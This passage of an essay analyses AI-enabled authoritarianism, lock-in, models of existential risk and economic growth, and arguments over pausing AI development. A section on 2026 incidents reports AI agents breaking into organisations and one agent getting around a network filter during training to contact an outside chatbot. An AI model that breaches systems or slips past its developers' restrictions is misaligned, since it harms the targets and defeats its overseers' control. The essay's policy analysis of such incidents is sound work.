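Sania and colleagues chose systems that already fitted a definition of AI-enabled authoritarianism and had enough public documentation in English, so their six cases can't show how common such systems are. They also didn't measure whether people protested less. The cases do show that a leader who wanted to remove the checks on an elected office might find many of the necessary systems already running, with data that officials had collected for other reasons.

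Governments can buy these tools even if they can't build them. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a Quartz article by Stephen Kafeero on the Ugandan government's use of Huawei's facial recognition against dissent after anti-government protests. The government was also exploring links between the system and the tax and immigration authorities. Local organisations called for a ban, with little or no effect.

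### What has ended earlier regimes

Most dictatorships do not last, so a permanent one would have to avoid whatever ended the others. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, such a regime would have to dominate a substantial part of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. No totalitarian state has come close to meeting these conditions.

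Governments such as those of Stalin, Hitler and Mao killed more than 100 million civilians. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that only a small fraction of this brutality was needed to stay in power, because its main purpose was to remake human nature. A ruler who wanted only to stay in office could therefore be much less violent, and might provoke less resistance.

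Regimes have ended, or softened beyond recognition, in four main ways.

**Death of the leader.** Caplan recounts in extracts on Econlib (2005) that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy after Mao. He suggests in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* that this is because revolutions bring ruthless true believers to power, so little improves until that generation has died.

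Successors also tend to have different values from the rulers they replace. The politics blog Abandoned Footnotes describes a common pattern in communist states, where a radical first ruler gives way to officials who care more about their own privileges and about preventing revolt. East Germany's change from Ulbricht to Honecker is an example.

**Revolt.** The economist Ludwig von Mises thought that any ruler, autocrat or democrat, who defied public opinion was bound to fail. In a separate paper, Caplan (2008) argues that the threat of revolution constrains dictators less than Mises believed. If he is right, stopping protest prolongs a regime less than it seems to.

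**Defeat.** Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, and the Allies destroyed it in less than thirteen.

Finnveden, the physicist Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could weaken all four. A ruler could store a detailed statement of goals digitally, in many copies with error-correcting codes, so the goals would outlive the ruler unchanged. AI systems built to pursue those goals could replace officials, soldiers and scientists. If one system began to behave differently, the others could compare it with the stored original and reset it.

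This removes the need for a human successor and prevents the gradual change that turned revolutionaries into careerists. It also makes revolt much harder, because no dissenter would hold an essential job. The argument depends on developers being able to reliably give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do for systems that capable.

Protecting the institution from defeat requires a stronger assumption. They argue that it could last for millions of years if those who hold most of the world's economic and military power agree to set it up and arm it. Without that dominance, a rival could still destroy it.

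### How low the risk of ending has to fall

To last, a regime would have to close nearly all of these routes. Suppose its yearly chance of ending is 2% through the leader's death and 1% each through drift, revolt and defeat.

| What AI prevents | Yearly chance of ending | Years until the regime is as likely as not to have ended |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 14 |
| Revolt | 4% | 17 |
| Revolt, drift and failed succession | 1% | 69 |
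| Nine-tenths of every route | 0.5% | 138 |

For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its yearly chance of ending would have to be about 0.07%. A regime that controlled its population perfectly but still faced a 1% yearly risk of defeat would probably be gone within a lifetime. It could still be a disaster for everyone who lived under it, and its successor might inherit ruined institutions.

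### Whether lock-in could come before transformative AI

Whether lock-in can happen before AGI depends partly on how lock-in is defined. *What is lock-in?* quotes Pablo Stafforini and Matthew van der Merwe, who call a property of the world locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. This definition leaves open whether lock-in could come before AGI. Riedel's narrower definition rules that out because it requires an AGI that is the single highest decision-maker and whose values don't change.

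The mechanisms support the same conclusion as Riedel's definition. Intermediate AI mainly helps a regime prevent revolts, through surveillance and censorship, and in the example, preventing every revolt would add only about three years to the regime's typical life. No present system could run a ministry for decades according to a dead leader's wishes, let alone defend a country. A lock-in before transformative AI would have to rely on other means, such as a world government with no rivals, with intermediate AI playing a supporting part at most.

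Intermediate AI could matter more by keeping a regime in place until transformative AI arrives. A regime with a 5% yearly risk of falling has a 54% chance of surviving the 12 years to Ord's median date. If AI cuts the yearly risk to 4%, the chance rises to 61%. The gain is under three points over 3 years, when the regime would probably survive anyway, and about one point over 100 years, when it would almost certainly fall. A ruler who still controlled a great power when transformative AI arrived could use it to try to make their position permanent. This is a legacy in the sense used earlier, because the harm lies in who holds power when the transition begins.

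Karnofsky also thinks transformative AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he called lock-in a weak point of his own case. He admitted that his main discussion of it was hand-wavy and supported only by Riedel's informal notes. *AGI and Lock-In* covers the subject much more fully, but its argument is about what a sufficiently capable and reliable technology would permit, and no historical record can test it.

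### Rivals, errors and defectors

Caplan gives the clearest reason to think that competition between states prevents lasting totalitarianism. A regime that wants loyal successors has to shield them from foreign ideas, but then it falls behind countries that learn from one another. If it lets its future leaders see the outside world, some lose faith in the system. Only a regime without rivals escapes this dilemma, so Caplan saw the main political danger in movement towards world government.

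In 2008 he put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more at 5% (Econlib 2008), or about 0.5% a century if spread evenly. His chapter gave 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and 0.1% if it did not fall at all. These are one person's guesses, made before modern AI, but the 250-fold gap shows how much he thought rivalry between countries reduced the risk. His warning also applies to proposals to put the most advanced AI under central international control. This might prevent a decisive catastrophe, but it could leave no one able to stop whoever captured the controlling body.

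AI could partly undermine Caplan's argument. If machines did the research, a closed country could keep up technologically without sending its future leaders abroad. Beraja and colleagues' finding that repression can stimulate innovation also counts somewhat against the argument, but it covers only one technology in one country that traded heavily with the rest of the world.

Errors could also weaken a regime that relies on AI. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI may make autocrats worse informed. People who fear punishment hide what they think, so a system trained on their behaviour learns a false picture of their views, and the government acts on it with more confidence. Preventing protests also removes one of the few reliable signs of public opinion a dictator gets. More capable AI might detect some of this concealment. But if every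 office ran copies of the same model, they would all make the same mistakes, with no independent officials to notice them.

Defection would become rarer but would not disappear. A ruler who replaced an army with machines would still depend on the people who train, update and guard them. There would be fewer of these people than there were Stasi officers, but each would have far more power, because one engineer with access to the model could change whom it obeys. Hidden loyalties therefore threaten dictators too. A ruler might respond by letting AI systems maintain one another, which would bring back the risk that a misaligned system keeps the power for itself.

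Errors and defections would probably become less frequent as AI improved, so they are more likely to bring down a regime built on intermediate AI than one built on AGI. Better AI does less to protect a regime from rivals, since a rival with equally good AI remains dangerous. Rivalry is therefore the most reliable protection against permanent rule, but it also drives arms races and raises the risk of war.

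## Whether near-term AI lowers risk more than it raises it

Intermediate AI could do harm in the ways described so far, but it can also help people repair software and develop vaccines. Economic growth gives governments more money for precautions, and a frightening but limited accident may persuade them to spend it. If dangerous abilities spread slowly, everyone else has time to prepare.

### Faster growth and a shorter dangerous period

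Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how total risk changes if all technology develops faster. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. The hazard accumulated at each level of technology is the yearly rate multiplied by the years the world spends there. If technology develops twice as fast, the world spends half as long at every level and accumulates half as much hazard.

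Suppose the world faces 50 years of dangerous technology, with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year, followed by lasting safety. The total risk over those 50 years is 9.5%. If technology developed twice as fast and the annual risk stayed the same, the dangerous period would last 25 years and the total risk would be 4.9%. If development stopped halfway, the annual risk would stay at 0.2% and a catastrophe would eventually be almost certain. People living through faster development could easily misjudge its effect on risk, because they would notice dangerous technologies arriving sooner but not the years of risk they had avoided.

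The model does not assume that technology ever becomes safe. If the hazard never falls close to zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed of development, so faster development can't make it more likely, though it can make it happen sooner. In that case, a society that stops at a low level of technology may last much longer than one that keeps growing.

### Whether wealth buys safety

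This simple model gives no reason to expect the danger to pass, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. The hazard rate becomes

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. The rest pays for safety, either through direct spending, for example on detecting pandemics, or through bans on risky production. A positive α means that technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. They also assume that β is larger than α, so a society that spent all its extra income on safety could bring the hazard down.

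A poor society consumes everything it produces, because its people need the goods more than a small reduction in risk. As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less and the future it could lose is worth more, so it gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate can therefore rise and then fall, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve economists have proposed for pollution. In *Securing Posterity*, an essay in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner points out that people already sacrifice much more to prevent deaths than they did a century ago.

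Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a 10% rise in income adds the same amount to a person's well-being however rich they are, and if γ is above 1, it adds less the richer they are. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, and most of the estimates Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on are above 1.

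They also run a simulation that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set growth at 2% a year and today's hazard at 0.1% a year, and the hazard begins to fall about 25 years from now. In the simulation, humanity's chance of surviving from today on is about 65%. A sudden ten-year advance in all technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

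That is a small gain. According to the 2022 guess described earlier, one extra year of alignment research lowers the step risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, more than the whole ten-year leap does. Both figures depend on assumed inputs, but they suggest that speed matters more through its effect on the step risk than through shortening exposure.

Actual spending on AI safety looks much lower than the planner would choose. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% from Covid-19, and that many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI, even if future generations are given no weight. For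 the United States, that would be more than $310 billion a year, far above current spending (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

Ord estimated in 2020 that about $100 million a year went specifically to reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is probably a great underestimate because it leaves out the cost of regulation and general safety measures. But even a hundred times Ord's figure would be only about a thirtieth of Jones's minimum. Wealth may still buy safety eventually, but the richest countries now spend far less on it than the model assumes.

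### When faster growth adds risk

The result changes if the danger comes from developing a technology instead of living with it. For this case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly hazard grow with the speed of development raised to a power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed halves the time and multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ, so the total hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). The total falls by about 30% if ζ is 0.5, stays the same if ζ is 1, and doubles if ζ is 2. In a race where companies skip tests to save time, ζ is plausibly above 1.

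Even then, good policy can make speed safer if one precaution covers many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against outbreaks from any laboratory in the area, however many there are, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

In the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Growth lowers risk in their model partly because it brings strict regulation sooner, and in the 2024 version they explicitly reject reading the paper as an argument against regulating risky technologies. 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating the paper as a case against slowing down in general.

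The assumption that matters most for AI is that everything, including safety, speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves with time, however fast technology advances. Moderate growth there leaves humanity a chance of survival, but faster growth makes a catastrophe certain. AI may well speed up technology more than safety, since it accelerates programming and some research far more than the making of laws and treaties.

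Competition is another problem because fear of conquest can drive a country to build dangerous technology however rich it is, as a comment on an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. It adds that the values of transformative AI might be fixed before anyone realises how dangerous growth has become, and that the AI might then never take the necessary precautions.

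### Whether the danger has to pass

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that a dangerous period must give way to a safe one. His *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) builds on a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In a simple version, every century carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, so humanity can expect to complete four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to only five, because the 20% risk returns in the next century. People who believe the risk is very high therefore need a reason to expect a lasting fall before they can claim that reducing it now has enormous value.

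Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that earlier writers mostly asserted such a fall in risk without defending it, and they offer the Kuznets curve as a defence. According to *Summary*, Harris's (2023) outline of Thorstad's later paper, Thorstad objected that the draft he read of their paper tied risk to consumption, although technology plausibly drives the worst dangers. In the newer version, technology raises the hazard directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers his objection.

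It only partly resolves the doubt, because the model still assumes that giving up enough consumption can reduce any danger. This is plausible for pandemics, where money buys detection and vaccines, but much less so for war between rivals, each of which may see the other's spending as a threat.

### How much risk growth is worth

A government might accept a higher risk in exchange for longer and richer lives. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models this trade-off. An American values a year of life at about $250,000 and consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. In the paper's first model, using AI is worthwhile only if the growth it brings is more than about six times the yearly chance of extinction, and this multiple rises as people get richer.

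Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 1, society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the cumulative chance of extinction would reach one in three. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 2%, society shouldn't use AI at all.

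In his second model, society takes the whole risk at once. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that it should accept.

| What AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth adds little to the well-being of people who are already comfortable. Longer lives are worth far more, because they directly offset the risk of dying.

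These benefits come from transformative AI, and intermediate AI offers less. If it added half a percentage point to yearly growth, Jones's rule of six would justify a yearly risk of death of about 0.08% per person. The LEAP experts' 5% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 works out to about 0.07% a year. If such a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, each person's yearly risk of dying in one would be about 0.007%, so the risk would be acceptable under his rule.

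Under Jones's test, a technology can therefore be worth adopting even if it raises total catastrophic risk. The test also treats a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of one person in ten, which Jones acknowledges many people would reject. If future generations count almost as much as living people, society should accept hardly any risk without health gains, but up to about 90% with them, because so many future people would live longer.

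But delaying the use of AI is usually an option too. Jones notes that waiting may be best while safety research can still lower the risk. Tom Houlden extended the model to include pauses, and the August 2025 correction to Houlden (2024), *'The AI Dilemma'*, reports that some pause is optimal in certain cases.

### Defensive tools before offensive ones

A government can try to change the order in which technologies arrive by hastening protective ones and delaying dangerous ones. Bostrom called this differential technological development in 2002. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may lower pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research.

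The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that banning technologies could work and thought people would have to adapt as they went along. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) accepts that he may be right in the long run, but argues that delaying a danger by several years could be very valuable if transformative AI is close. A head start for defence is worth most in that case, because there is little time to catch up later.

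AI is hard to sort into protective and dangerous kinds, because a model that can find software flaws for the software's owner can also find them for an attacker. Developers can more easily control who gets a new ability first, as OpenAI did with Astra, but that control lasts only until other developers catch up.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that societies should prepare for the spread of dangerous AI abilities as well as trying to prevent it. They can make harmful uses harder, defend against those that happen, and repair the damage afterwards. Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy, has called the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer".

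In cybersecurity, that interval is roughly the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones. Its value depends on how fast defenders work. If they repair 30% of the remaining flaws each month, 24% are left after four months and 8% after seven. If they repair only 10% a month, 66% and 48% are left. A hospital that repairs flaws at the slower rate would therefore gain less from three extra months of delay than from repairing them as fast as a software company does.

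The interval also helps only if defenders know it has begun. If the most capable systems stay private, as most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected, hospitals and vaccine makers won't know what to prepare for.

Yann LeCun, a leading sceptic of AI catastrophe, is more optimistic about adaptation. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses an interview in which he argues that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. For example, he expects people's AI assistants to screen out manipulative messages much as spam filters do. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled permanently, answers that people recover from a failure of cybersecurity but get no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

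Each argument applies to a different kind of danger. Countermeasures have worked well against harms that people survive and can study, and most harms from intermediate AI are of this kind. But this record is not evidence that people would survive the first failure of a much more powerful system.

### What the accidents of 2026 changed

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that an AI system could not do without humans until machines ran mines, power stations and chip factories. They expected plenty of warning, because each major step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene. They also thought that work on present harms, such as manipulation by AI, would reduce the long-term danger. People's response to the incidents of 2026 is a small test of whether they act on warnings.

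OpenAI and Anthropic reacted within weeks to breaches by their models. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. After Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the company stopped outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

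OpenAI's first response was not enough. On 20 September, about three weeks after the delayed run began, one of its agents got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI then announced a broader pause, which also covered testing its most capable models with tools. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and probably reduced its revenue, but the company alone decided when to stop and when it was safe to continue.

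Governments did less. On 29 September six companies signed an accord with the White House that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force, and the Associated Press called it self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The US–China channel for AI incidents responds more directly to the new danger.

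Other measures that look like responses to the breach began before it. The US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into the leading AI companies was under way before OpenAI disclosed the breach, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also predates the breach. In July, a European Union law that was already in preparation postponed duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

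The accidents have not visibly slowed development since October. By December AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than the one OpenAI had held back, so work on stronger systems had continued or resumed. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was nearly twice as fast as before, over a period that includes the months of the pauses.

So far, companies have fixed particular faults after accidents more quickly than governments have passed binding rules. A few months is a short time for legislation, and none of these incidents is known to have killed anyone. Governments tightened banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, but only after enormous losses. An AI accident that killed many people might similarly lead to stricter laws.

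### The dispute over pace

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company agreed. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up part of the argument in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

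An agreement on the speed of AI development is harder to reach, because a company that slows down alone may only lose its lead. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). This fits his administration's earlier AI Action Plan, which called it imperative for the United States and its allies to win the AI race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note.

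Supporters of faster AI development also argue that it could improve safety, because more capable AI could do alignment research. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher for this purpose, but disbanded the team responsible in 2024 and reportedly never gave it the promised 20% of the company's computing power, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Faster progress would help alignment research only if companies set aside enough computing power for it.

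Another objection to a pause is that unused computing power may build up during it. If companies stop training models but keep buying chips and improving algorithms, the first model trained afterwards could be a sudden jump in capability. OpenAI made a related argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), where it expected that if AGI came earlier, there would be less unused computing power and the final phase would therefore be slower.

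In Crox's comparison, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, so the first training run after a one-year pause could use almost eleven times as much as the last one before it. Developers would be no further ahead than without the pause, but they would have skipped the models in between, which would have given warnings and time to adapt.

This objection is strong against a long pause that bans only training. It is weaker if the pause also cuts the revenue that pays for new chips, or if regulators afterwards limit how much larger each new model can be. It hardly applies to short pauses, because at the same growth rate a two-week delay allows an increase of only about 10%. It also applies less to a steady slowdown like the one Amodei proposed, in which companies would keep releasing intermediate models, but less often.

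The earlier comparison of state and step risk also applies to such a slowdown. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, one more year at today's level of technology lowers humanity's chance of survival by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a year's delay could be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk from the arrival of transformative AI by only 0.1 percentage points. That would require developers to use the year for safety and rivals not to use it to overtake them.
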